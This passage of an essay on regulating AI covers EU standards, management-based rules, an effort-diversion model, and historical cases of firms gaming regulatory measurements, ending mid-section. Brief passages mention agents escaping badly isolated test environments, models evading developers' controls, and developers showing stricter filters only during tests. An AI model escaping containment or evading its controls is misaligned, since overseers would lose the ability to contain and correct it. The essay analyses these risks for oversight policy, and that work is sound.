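| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286:2026 | Published in July 2026; in force since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert |
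| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | In development |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy of computer vision | 15 | prEN 18281 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Bias | 10 | prEN 18283 | In development |

ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the committee finished the risk management draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, with a revised scope, before opening it to public comment.

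The delay is weaker evidence about AI than it might seem, because European standards take six years to write on average, according to Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*, a Romanian news report. The Commission now wants to cut that to four. The quality management standard took just under three and a half years from the first request to citation, while the original timetable allowed 23 months for all ten subjects.

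### Which requirements resisted standardisation

The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards shows why some subjects are harder to standardise than others. A standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible, so that others can objectively verify a company's compliance. A toy standard can easily meet these conditions, for instance by stating how hard a tester must pull on a teddy bear's eye.

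The checklist also says that requirements should be about the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. The first standard to pass was a quality management standard, which is mostly about the company. The Commission could hardly have insisted on the rule, because Article 17 itself regulates how the company works. A checklist designed for products is poorly suited to management-based law.

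Procedures are relatively easy to standardise because the same ones can apply to a tumour detector and a recruitment tool. The companies behind both can name a responsible manager, record changes and keep test results. The drafters also had decades of experience with quality management in other industries, which may explain equally well why they finished early. The logging standard is still unfinished, although logging is also easy to specify.

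Accuracy is harder to standardise because the right measure depends on the task. The draft in Luxembourg's list covers only computer vision, and its methods would be little use for a chatbot that advises on benefit claims. Human oversight is also difficult. A standard can require a stop button, but it is harder to check whether the person overseeing the system pays attention. If staff overrule a system in one case out of 1,000, the system may be excellent, or the staff may be approving whatever it recommends.

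Bias raises a different problem. Suppose a recruitment tool assesses 1,000 men, of whom 400 are qualified, and 1,000 women, of whom 200 are qualified. It selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified applicants in each group.

| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualified people selected | 320 | 160 |
| Unqualified people selected | 60 | 80 |
| Share of the group selected | 38% | 24% |
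| Share of those selected who are qualified | 84% | 67% |

A selection tool can have the same error rates for both sexes and still select far more men, and the women it selects may be less likely to be qualified than the men. As long as the groups differ in their qualifications, no adjustment can simultaneously equalise the error rates, the selection rates and the share of qualified people among those selected. A standard can specify how to calculate all three, but choosing which one must be equal is a political decision about fairness. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, told Euronews (2025) that the EU was using standards to implement requirements on fundamental rights, fairness and bias for the first time.

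The drafters face a similar dilemma over risk management. If their standard lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, companies can make the arbitrary choices that the checklist forbids. If it sets a limit, a private committee will have decided a question that EU legislators left open.

### Who sits on the committee

Once the EU cites a standard, such decisions have legal consequences, so it matters who made them. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) argued that companies including Microsoft, Amazon and Google were deeply involved in the drafting and that independent experts were outnumbered. The group then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions.

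The Commission replied in February 2026 that, according to a questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. It also argued that the work needs technical expertise from industry, which will be the main user of the standards. But an "independent" could be a consultant with industry clients, so the complainants want consultants to name their clients. The Commission has no official statistics of its own, and the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, so outsiders cannot check either side's account of the balance.

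The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, notes that the court took no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission argues that drafts have no legal effect before citation and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

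On 27 November the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting of the standards more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The quality management standard had taken legal effect six weeks earlier, but most of the others, including the one on bias, were still drafts. Publishing minutes would show who had argued for which measure, though it would not solve the fairness problem in the recruitment example.

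### Paperwork and self-set limits

Critics often say that management-based rules reward paperwork. A company can produce a register of 300 risks, each with a precaution marked "complete", without anyone having tested the precautions. Inspectors may focus on paperwork too, because a missing signature is easier to prove than a poor judgement.

A more serious criticism is that the company decides what is safe. All three main instruments let companies set their own risk limits, and a company that wants to release a model has an interest in setting a loose one. Competition makes this worse, since a cautious developer may lose customers to a rival that also complies with the law but has a looser limit.

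Management-based rules also assume that the company understands its product better than the government does. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examined four regimes, including the EU's AI Act, and found that all of them expect companies to identify risks, add safeguards, watch for failures and make corrections. This works only if someone in the company can foresee the risks and control them. An AI agent chooses its own way of reaching a goal, so even its operator may not expect what it does. Knowledge is also split between companies. A bank may never learn of weaknesses that a model's developer knows about, and the developer doesn't know all the ways the model is used.

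Reed and colleagues conclude that regulators should oversee developers and other suppliers as well as the businesses that use the AI. That would help more with risks that somebody in the supply chain knows about than with risks that arise only when several companies' software interacts, which none of them may have seen before.

Defenders reply that lawmakers can add audits and specific minimum duties to a general duty to manage risk. An outside auditor can compare a company's risk plan with what its staff do, and can challenge weak reasoning. METR, for example, found that part of an Anthropic risk report did not support its conclusion. A minimum duty takes one decision away from the company. For example, a law could require developers to keep logs of their agents' actions for a year, or to have someone try to break out of a test environment before running hacking evaluations in it.

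Minimum duties suit only some risks. A duty to keep logs is practical because an inspector can check that the logs exist, compare them between companies and look for gaps. Logs do not prevent harm, but they help investigators find its cause. A minimum standard for "harmful manipulation" would be much harder to write. Companies may treat the minimum as all that the law expects, so the general duty has to remain in force alongside it. The regulator must also be willing to penalise a company that met every specific requirement but ignored an obvious danger.

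### Principles first, detailed rules later

*From Principles to Rules* recommends that lawmakers begin regulating frontier AI with broad principles, such as a duty to develop and release models safely. Regulators would closely supervise how each developer applies these principles while building their own expertise. The requirements would then probably become more specific as people learn which practices work.

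The paper bases this on the assumptions that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, that many safety practices are still new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. Unlike critics of management-based rules, it associates box-ticking with detailed rules. A company can keep running a prescribed test after the test has stopped being useful. Paperwork can therefore displace safety under either approach, and how specific the law is may matter less than whether the regulator has staff who can tell a good safety argument from a bad one.

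Principles are expensive to supervise and leave companies uncertain, which is harder on small firms than on those with large legal departments. The EU has dealt with this in two opposite ways. For general-purpose models, it introduced broad duties first, with a voluntary code to interpret them and officials to question developers. For high-risk systems, it has postponed the duties while it waits for detailed standards, so neither protects the public in the meantime.

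Developers are better placed to choose safety methods than to set limits on risk. Their engineers probably know more than officials about how to monitor an agent, but they have no special authority to decide how much danger other people should accept. Starting with principles also lets the largest developers establish their own practices as normal before anyone writes the rules. A regulator can reduce this advantage by collecting the same information from every developer from the start, even while it lets them choose their own methods.

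Regulators can write detailed rules for some practices sooner than for others. The attack on Hugging Face gave them good evidence that agents can escape from a badly isolated test environment, and an inspector can test the isolation directly. There is no comparable evidence about when a chatbot's influence on its users' political opinions becomes harmful manipulation, so for now a law can do little more than require the developer to investigate and explain its conclusions.

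## How companies respond when only some things are measured

A company has a limited number of safety engineers. If inspectors check whether its test environments are isolated, and nobody checks whether its chatbot manipulates users, the company has a reason to move engineers from the second problem to the first. The public may end up less safe, even if the company does the measured work honestly. The company may also score well without doing the work. The evidence on both responses is much better in other industries than in AI, because regulators there have set targets for decades and researchers have found independent ways to check the results.

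### A company with two kinds of work

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure output well and their workers would respond strongly to bonuses. A bonus for one task draws effort away from the others. For example, teachers whose pay depends on exam results have less reason to teach anything the exam leaves out.

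A simple version of the model fits a regulated company. Suppose the company does an amount a of work that the regulator measures, such as making its model pass a published safety test. It also does an amount b of work that no outsider measures, such as looking for dangers the test leaves out. Its total cost is:

cost = (a<sup>2</sup> + b<sup>2</sup> + 2gab) / 2

The number g shows how far the two kinds of work compete for the same people and computers. If g is 0, doing more of one does not make the other more expensive. If g is close to 1, they compete almost completely. The company has its own reasons to be safe, such as its reputation and the conscience of its staff, and these make each unit of either kind of work worth m to it. The regulator adds s to the value of each unit of measured work, for example by threatening fines. The company then chooses a and b to make this as large as possible:

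m(a + b) + sa − cost

At the best choice, the last unit of each kind of work is worth exactly what it costs. This means that m + s = a + gb and m = b + ga, which gives:

a = (m(1 − g) + s) / (1 − g<sup>2</sup>)

b = (m(1 − g) − gs) / (1 − g<sup>2</sup>)

Increasing the pressure s raises the amount of measured work, a, and, if g is above zero, lowers the amount of unmeasured work, b. Suppose m is 1, g is 0.5, and a unit of unmeasured work adds three times as much to safety as a unit of measured work, so that safety equals a + 3b.

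| Pressure on measured work (s) | Measured work (a) | Unmeasured work (b) | Safety (a + 3b) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

A regulator who saw only the second column would conclude that moderate pressure had doubled the company's safety work, although safety had fallen by an eighth. Above s = 1 the company has no unmeasured work left to drop, so more pressure raises safety again. Safety returns to 2.67 when s reaches 1.67, but by then the company is spending more than five times as much on safety as at the start.

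Pressure on measured work can also help from the start. If a unit of unmeasured work is worth v times as much as a unit of measured work, each extra unit of pressure changes safety by (1 − gv) / (1 − g<sup>2</sup>), so pressure helps whenever gv is less than 1. With g at 0.2 instead of 0.5, raising the pressure s from 0 to 0.5 increases safety from 3.33 to 3.54. The two kinds of work may even support each other, which makes g negative. For example, detailed logs are easy for an inspector to check and also help engineers find faults that nobody asked about.

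Pressure also helps when a company has no motive of its own to be safe, because it has no unmeasured work to cut. The regulator may find a way to measure b. If it then applied the same pressure of 0.5 to both kinds of work in the first example, a and b would each rise to 1 and safety would reach 4.

Nobody has estimated g or v for an AI company, so the model cannot predict whether a particular rule will backfire. It does suggest first finding out what work the company would stop doing under the rule and how much that work is worth. The model also assumes that the company does the measured work, but companies and local governments have often found it cheaper to change the measurement instead.

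### Clean air every sixth day

America's Clean Air Act limits fine particles in outdoor air. Counties that exceed the limits face stricter controls on their factories and can lose federal money for roads. Because sampling is expensive, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many monitoring sites take readings only once every six days, and it publishes the calendar in advance.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air on monitored and unmonitored days at sites that took readings once every six days. The satellite detected 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days, roughly the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Weather is an unlikely explanation, because hardly anything except the monitoring calendar repeats every six days. The gap disappeared after a site closed, and it did not appear at sites that took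 readings every day.

The average gap was small, but it was over 7% when a county's recent readings were close to the legal limit, and almost zero when the same county had recently had clean air. If the air is 7% cleaner on the one monitored day than on the other five, the average of monitored days is about 6% below the true average, which could bring a county from just above the limit to just below it. The satellite passes once a day and measures the whole column of air, so the official readings may have been off by a somewhat different amount.

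Zou could not observe which factories cut back. But he found that local governments, which bear the penalties, were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue public warnings asking people to pollute less. He also found that the gap between monitored and unmonitored days came from lower pollution on monitored days, with no sign that emissions rose on other days to compensate. So the schedule did make the air slightly cleaner one day in six.

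Continuous monitoring would remove the opportunity to pollute more on days without readings. According to old EPA figures that Zou cites, daily readings cost about $41,000 a year for each site, against $21,000 for a reading every sixth day. Moving the roughly 600 sites on that schedule to daily readings would cost about $12 million more a year. Monitors could still be switched off strategically, however. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors for signs of such shutdowns and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of suspicious monitors.

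An AI developer that knows when the government will test its model, and which version, is like a county that knows its monitoring schedule. It could use its strictest filters during the test and relax them later. An agency could make this harder by using the public product as a customer would and testing it on unannounced dates.

### Cars that save fuel in the laboratory

Before 2007, Europe had no rules that depended directly on a car's fuel consumption. That year the EU announced a limit on the average carbon emissions of the cars each manufacturer sells, and over the following years many governments tied car taxes to emissions. The emissions figures came from a laboratory test that carmakers had already used for about a decade to inform consumers.

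Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared laboratory fuel ratings with the fuel that more than 250,000 Dutch drivers bought over twelve years. The difference was small and fairly stable for cars built before 2007, then rose sharply. Cars from the 2014 model year used over 50% more fuel on the road than in the laboratory, so a car rated at 4 litres per 100 kilometres would use more than 6. About 65% of the improvement in official ratings since the policy began was false.

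Carmakers could do this without falsifying any readings. The procedure did not expressly forbid them from modifying the test car, so they could take off the side mirrors, tape over the seams in the bodywork and over-inflate the tyres. They could also choose engine technology that did well at the speeds used in the test. The laboratories were formally independent, but the carmakers paid them.

Most of the drivers in the sample had company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven less economically than other people. But this can explain the rise only if their driving became much less economical just as the new rules arrived. The pattern was also similar for all carmakers. The evidence still rests on timing, because Reynaert and Sallee could not observe what each company did to its test cars. Even so, it is a good example of Goodhart's law, since the test was a reasonable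 guide to fuel use until governments attached money to it.

Reynaert and Sallee (2021) conclude that people who bought cars with gamed ratings were on balance better off, even when the ratings fooled them. Honest compliance would have pushed them towards less desirable cars, and manufacturers saved money by gaming and passed some of it on through lower prices. The loss fell on everyone affected by the extra emissions.

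Ordinary users of an AI model might have little reason to complain if its developer gamed a test of whether the model helps with biological weapons. They would probably get the model sooner and with fewer irritating refusals, while the risk fell on other people. A developer whose model writes bad software loses customers to competitors, but competition would do little to expose a false score on a test for rare disasters.

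### Shorter waits and cancelled eye appointments

From 2001 the Department of Health in England gave each hospital, ambulance service and other health organisation a yearly star rating. The rating combined about 50 kinds of targets, including a small group of key ones, and managers could lose their jobs over a poor result. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call the system "targets and terror". Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar health services without star ratings, so they offer a rough comparison.

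The official results were impressive. The share of emergency department patients who spent more than four hours there fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. In March 2003, almost nobody in England was waiting more than 12 months for planned hospital treatment, while the shares in the other three UK countries were 10%, 16% and 22%.

According to official figures for 2004/05, 96% of emergency patients were seen within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had been. The survey figure was 69% two years earlier, so patients also reported a real improvement, though a smaller one than in the official figures.

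Some of the difference came from gaming. A third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to fall under the eight-minute target. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident they could see them within four hours of bringing them inside. Others met a limit on how long patients could wait on a trolley by moving the trolleys into hallways and calling them beds.

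These tricks made the measured work look better than it was. A major hospital also moved resources away from unmeasured work, as the effort model predicts. To meet its target for new eye patients, it cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their sight over two years, and Bevan and Hood think this figure is probably too low.

The reviewed studies found gaming or misreporting at between 7% and 33% of organisations. The overall share is unknown because the studies covered different targets and nobody had audited the data systematically. Star ratings were also a poor guide to the quality of treatment. One comparison found no relationship between a hospital's rating and the quality of its adult critical care.

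Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the improvement was genuine, or how much worse unmeasured care became. The writer Nicholas Timmins, whom LSE quotes in an account of Bevan's research, has no doubt that the approach worked in England because it made managers concentrate on waiting times. The comparison with the other three countries supports him on waiting times, since the differences are probably too large to come only from bookkeeping, but it does not show whether patients as a whole were better off.

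Patients want to be seen quickly, so even a badly gamed waiting-time target in England pushed hospitals towards something valuable. Most AI rules lack this advantage. A target for the share of forbidden questions a chatbot refuses, for example, is further from anything the public wants, so it can do less good and as much harm.

### Auditors whom the factory does not choose

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories must hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Auditors who displease their clients can lose the next contract. Before 2009 or so, when researchers began to study the system, plants could buy an audit report for as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200, often less than the cost of taking the readings.

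For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose half the plants for a new audit system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate technical agency repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the agency's.

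Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut these false reports by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring better people.

The plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report because, in practice, the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. Honest auditing might achieve much less where officials rarely act on the results.

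Since the researchers introduced all the changes together, they cannot say how much each one contributed, though they have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped in the second year. The AI companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire external auditors, which is the arrangement that produced the false reports in Gujarat. Frontier developers get more public attention than dye factories, and their auditors may care more about their reputations, but nobody has yet tested this by repeating a random sample of an AI auditor's work.

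### Plans that reduce harm for a while

The rules in these examples set numerical limits. Many AI laws instead require companies to write and follow a plan. Coglianese and Crum cite two studies as evidence that this kind of rule can work.

During the 1990s, 14 American states made factories review their use of toxic chemicals and set their own goals for reducing it. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared just over 31,000 plants in states with and without these laws. Plants that had to plan reduced their toxic releases more, by roughly 30%, and were more likely to change their processes to produce less waste. The advantage had faded about six years after a state adopted its law.

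Factories may have found the cheap savings first and then run out of them. Managers may also have begun to copy out last year's plan. Coglianese and Crum call this danger risk management decay and would counter it with continual updates and audits. Plants in other states may also have caught up. The federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990 applied in every state and also had a significant effect on releases, according to the working paper *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*. Bennear's comparison between states removes the effect of the federal law only if that effect was similar in all of them. The factories also reported the release figures themselves, so some of the fall could be a change in reporting.

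The other study measures harm more directly. An American food safety rule requires juice producers to work out where germs could enter their process, monitor those points and correct any failures. *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) uses public health records from 1998 to 2008 to compare the change in illnesses linked to juice with the change in a comparison group. It estimates that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year and that its benefits compared well with its costs. The rule took effect in stages from 2002, so the data cover at most seven years of it and cannot show whether this effect fades too.

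The juice rule requires both planning and a treatment that reduces the most resistant relevant germ 100,000-fold, so the result supports combining planning duties with a hard minimum at least as well as it supports planning duties alone. Both studies also concern harm that could be counted, in pounds of chemicals or in sick people. If the first AI laws reduce risk by 30% for six years, there may be no figures to show it.

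### Employers that decide the law does not apply

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have certain automated hiring tools audited every year for bias by sex and race. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell job applicants about the tool. But the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool meets that test.

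For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the audit reports and applicant notices that New York City's Local Law 144 requires for some automated hiring tools. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The investigators could not tell whether the other employers had broken the law, did not use automated hiring tools, or had decided that the law did not cover their tools.

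The published audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, for example, the ratio is 0.7. American regulators traditionally become concerned when the ratio is below 0.8, and almost every published ratio was above that. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result could also stop using the tool, or decide that the law had never covered it, and publish nothing. An average of the published audits would then make the tools look fairer than they were.

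The New York State Comptroller's 2025 audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, suggests that the city made little effort to find violations. The responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. It reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the right department.

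The law's weak results therefore have at least two causes, employers' freedom to exempt themselves and poor enforcement, and the available evidence doesn't show how much each contributed. California's law for frontier developers leaves less room for self-exemption because its thresholds are set in computing operations and revenue. A company could still misreport those figures, but it would have to lie rather than interpret a phrase in its own favour.

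European companies may soon be able to avoid the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems by releasing products early. When the EU postponed the rules, it kept an exemption for systems put on the market before the rules apply, unless their makers significantly change them. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, gives the example of recruitment software, which could stay outside the Act indefinitely if a company starts selling it before 2 December 2027. Systems meant for public authorities would still have to comply from the end of 2030. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that companies with the riskiest products have the strongest incentive to hurry, because those products face the most obligations.

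This prediction is based on incentives, not on evidence of what companies have done, and it was made before the EU adopted the delay. The exemption may also be worth less for AI than for other products. Recruitment software that never changes will soon look out of date, and a large enough update would bring it under the Act. A company wanting to keep the exemption might hold back improvements, including ones that made the software fairer. Researchers could test the prediction by counting new high-risk products in the months before and after December 2027 and comparing the counts with those for similar products the Act does not cover. A rush just before the date, followed by a drop, would be good evidence of avoidance.

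### The best of 27 attempts

AI companies also respond to measurements that have no legal force. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which users see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. Companies advertise high rankings, and customers and investors notice them.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. Choosing the best of 27 scores raises the result even if the versions are equally good. If each score has a random error of about 10 points, the best will be about 20 points too high on average.

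Part of the gain from choosing the best version is real, because versions differ in quality. The site's operators also disputed parts of the analysis, including the size of the advantage. But Meta's highly ranked entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model it released to the public, so customers who relied on the ranking were using the score of a different model.

Some companies also received far more data from users' votes and questions than others. Google and OpenAI each received roughly a fifth of the total, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on increasing amounts of this data, its win rate on a test built from similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A model can improve that much at pleasing one set of users without becoming better in general.

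Companies are already tempted to test several versions of a model and publish only the best score, even when no regulator is involved, and a legal penalty for a low score would add to that temptation. The organisers of a ranking can reduce it with little effort by making companies register each version before testing and by publishing every result. A safety regulator could do the same by requiring developers to report all their attempts at a test, including those of abandoned versions.

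### Promises to governments

Before any law covered frontier models, governments asked companies for voluntary promises. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House, on subjects such as security testing and research on social risks. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored each company on the public evidence that it had kept them. The average score was just over half the available points, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On protecting the parameters of unreleased models from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

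The scores measure disclosure, and a company that protects its models well may have good reasons not to describe how. The 11 companies that scored zero therefore did not necessarily have poor security, but the public could not tell whether they had kept the promise, which makes it a weak safeguard.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit in February 2025. By late 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks. Some of those 12 had not signed the Seoul agreement, so fewer signatories kept the promise on time than that count suggests. Most of the best-known American developers published frameworks, which was easy to check, but it was much harder to check whether they followed them.

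Some cases depended on definitions. In March 2025 Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available to the public without the usual safety test report, which followed some weeks later. Google called the release experimental. Critics, including a group of British politicians, considered this a broken commitment because the public was already using the model. A company that can decide which releases count as experimental has a freedom similar to that of a county that could choose which days counted as monitored.

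California's SB 53 has made some of these promises enforceable since January 2026. The first public dispute came within weeks, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with a high level of hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had intended those safeguards for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

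An outside group could find the possible breach only because OpenAI had published both the framework and its assessment of the model. The dispute also shows how much can depend on one unclear sentence that the company wrote itself. *Trust but Verify* argues that California needs stronger independent evaluators to check companies' claims. A single allegation cannot show how often developers follow their frameworks, and nobody has yet compared several companies' promises with their internal records.

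### Whether a duty to keep promises weakens them

A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks gives them a reason to avoid precise promises. Soviet planners created a similar problem when they based each year's target on the previous year's output. Factory managers learned not to exceed the plan by much, because a very good year would bring a harder target. Bevan and Hood quote a Western economist's remark that a wise director fulfils the plan by 105% but never by 125%. An AI developer can avoid hard targets even more easily, because it writes the plan itself and can revise it whenever it likes.

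In February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic also added regular reports on its models' risks and a published roadmap of safety goals.

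The change fits the theory well because Anthropic replaced a strict promise, which others could have accused it of breaking, with reports and goals that are easier to meet. But the timing is weak evidence that the law caused the change, because companies were already loosening their frameworks.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar safeguards |
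| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models begin in the EU |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause |

OpenAI's change came five months before SB 53 became law and responds to the same worry as Anthropic's, that a cautious company will fall behind a careless one. Anthropic cited competition, the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, and the lack of government action. A company might give such reasons in any case, but they were plausible before California had a law.

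The law's low maximum fine also counts against the theory. But the threat of a public court case is probably a stronger motive than the fine, and lawyers tend to advise clients against binding promises even when fines are small. Anthropic publicly supported the bill before it passed, which could mean that it did not fear the duty, or that it already expected to be able to rewrite its promises.

One revision soon after a law takes effect would be unsurprising even if the law had no influence. Suppose each of five large developers has a 30% chance of loosening its framework in any six months, with or without a law. The chance that at least one of them does so in the first six months is:

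1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup> ≈ 83%

Comparing which promises developers weakened would give stronger evidence. If they weakened the promises that California can enforce but left the others alone, the law would be a likely cause. If they weakened both kinds equally, competition would be the better explanation. SB 53 requires developers to publish their reasons for significant changes, which helps a little, and a court case could bring out emails and drafts.

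Bennear could study how companies respond to regulation of toxic chemicals by comparing plants in different states, because each plant follows the law of the state it is in. Researchers cannot do the same for frontier AI developers, because a developer usually writes one framework for the whole world. When California changes the incentives, researchers have no version of the company under another state's law to compare it with.

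## Proposed alternatives

A company that knows what a regulator will measure can often improve the measurement without reducing the harm. Some reformers would therefore have the law forbid the harm itself or make the company pay for it. Others accept that someone has to judge a model before it does harm, but disagree about who that should be and how much they should be allowed to see.

### Naming the result

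An outcome rule requires a particular result, and in theory it doesn't matter why someone failed to achieve it. Data protection law works this way, while the rules for online platforms require care and skill in reducing risks. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, compared how the two approaches work for AI that acts without human approval.

One case concerns the Dutch tax authority, whose automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The data protection regulator rejected this defence because the authority had chosen to use the system and act on its results. If operators are held responsible for those choices, officials don't have to judge the procedures around a system that even its operator may be unable to predict or explain.

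In practice, regulators soften these duties. They publish guidance, and a company that followed it usually only has to correct the failure going forward. Officials also find it hard to justify a heavy penalty for an isolated failure by a company with good procedures. Reed and colleagues conclude that the duty shrinks to something like "due diligence", which brings the regulator back to judging procedures.

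Many laws require reasonable care instead of a definite result, and judges have no obvious way to decide what counts as reasonable care for an AI agent. Reed and colleagues suggest that the agent should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 already requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Where no agreed measure exists, other professionals could judge the agent's work as they judge each other's.

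An agent can meet this standard on average and still be more dangerous than the people it replaces. Suppose 100 bank clerks each settle 100 disputed payments a day and get 2% wrong, for a total of about 200 scattered mistakes a day. An AI agent handling all 10,000 cases gets 0.5% wrong on ordinary days, but one day in 200 a faulty update makes it get every case wrong. Its average error rate is about 1%, half that of the clerks, yet the clerks would almost never make 10,000 mistakes in a day. Comparing agents with humans also helps little with harm that no employee could cause, such as an attack by 700 coordinated agents.

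### A threshold of a billion dollars

Anthropic's draft bill for Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, also uses results as a criterion. The government could block a model's release or use only if the danger were foreseeable, imminent and very large, with damage above $1 billion or over 50 people dead or seriously hurt. CNA reports that the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model.

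These terms are defined by deaths and dollars, so no test score or amount of training compute would decide the case. But the judge would have to decide how likely the harm was before it happened. Suppose one model has a 2% chance of causing $5 billion in damage and another has a 30% chance of causing $900 million. The expected damage is $100 million for the first and $270 million for the second, but only the first could meet the draft's threshold.

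The judge would have few past cases to go on. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories has caused over $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The Commerce Department would have to argue from test results, near misses and expert opinion, so the court would still rely on proxies.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that the court would owe no deference to the department or to independent evaluators. The judge would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The department could never set standards for what counts as safe, and because the bill would override many state laws, only Congress could tighten the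 rules.

Anthropic had reason to want a court involved because the government had used export controls in June to make it suspend two models. A judge is a check on arbitrary decisions, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable", although weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act. But requiring the danger to be both foreseeable and imminent protects the company from officials' mistakes by making it much harder for them to act on an uncertain danger.

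*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough", and that the company promised to rewrite it. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Cimino added that the draft left out some things Anthropic would ultimately like in law.

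On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed broader powers that would let the government block releases, as well as internal training and use, that present "an unacceptable risk to the public" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). He would require a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. His principle contains no dollar figure, so officials could act earlier, but someone else would have to decide which risks are unacceptable.

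### A price on harm

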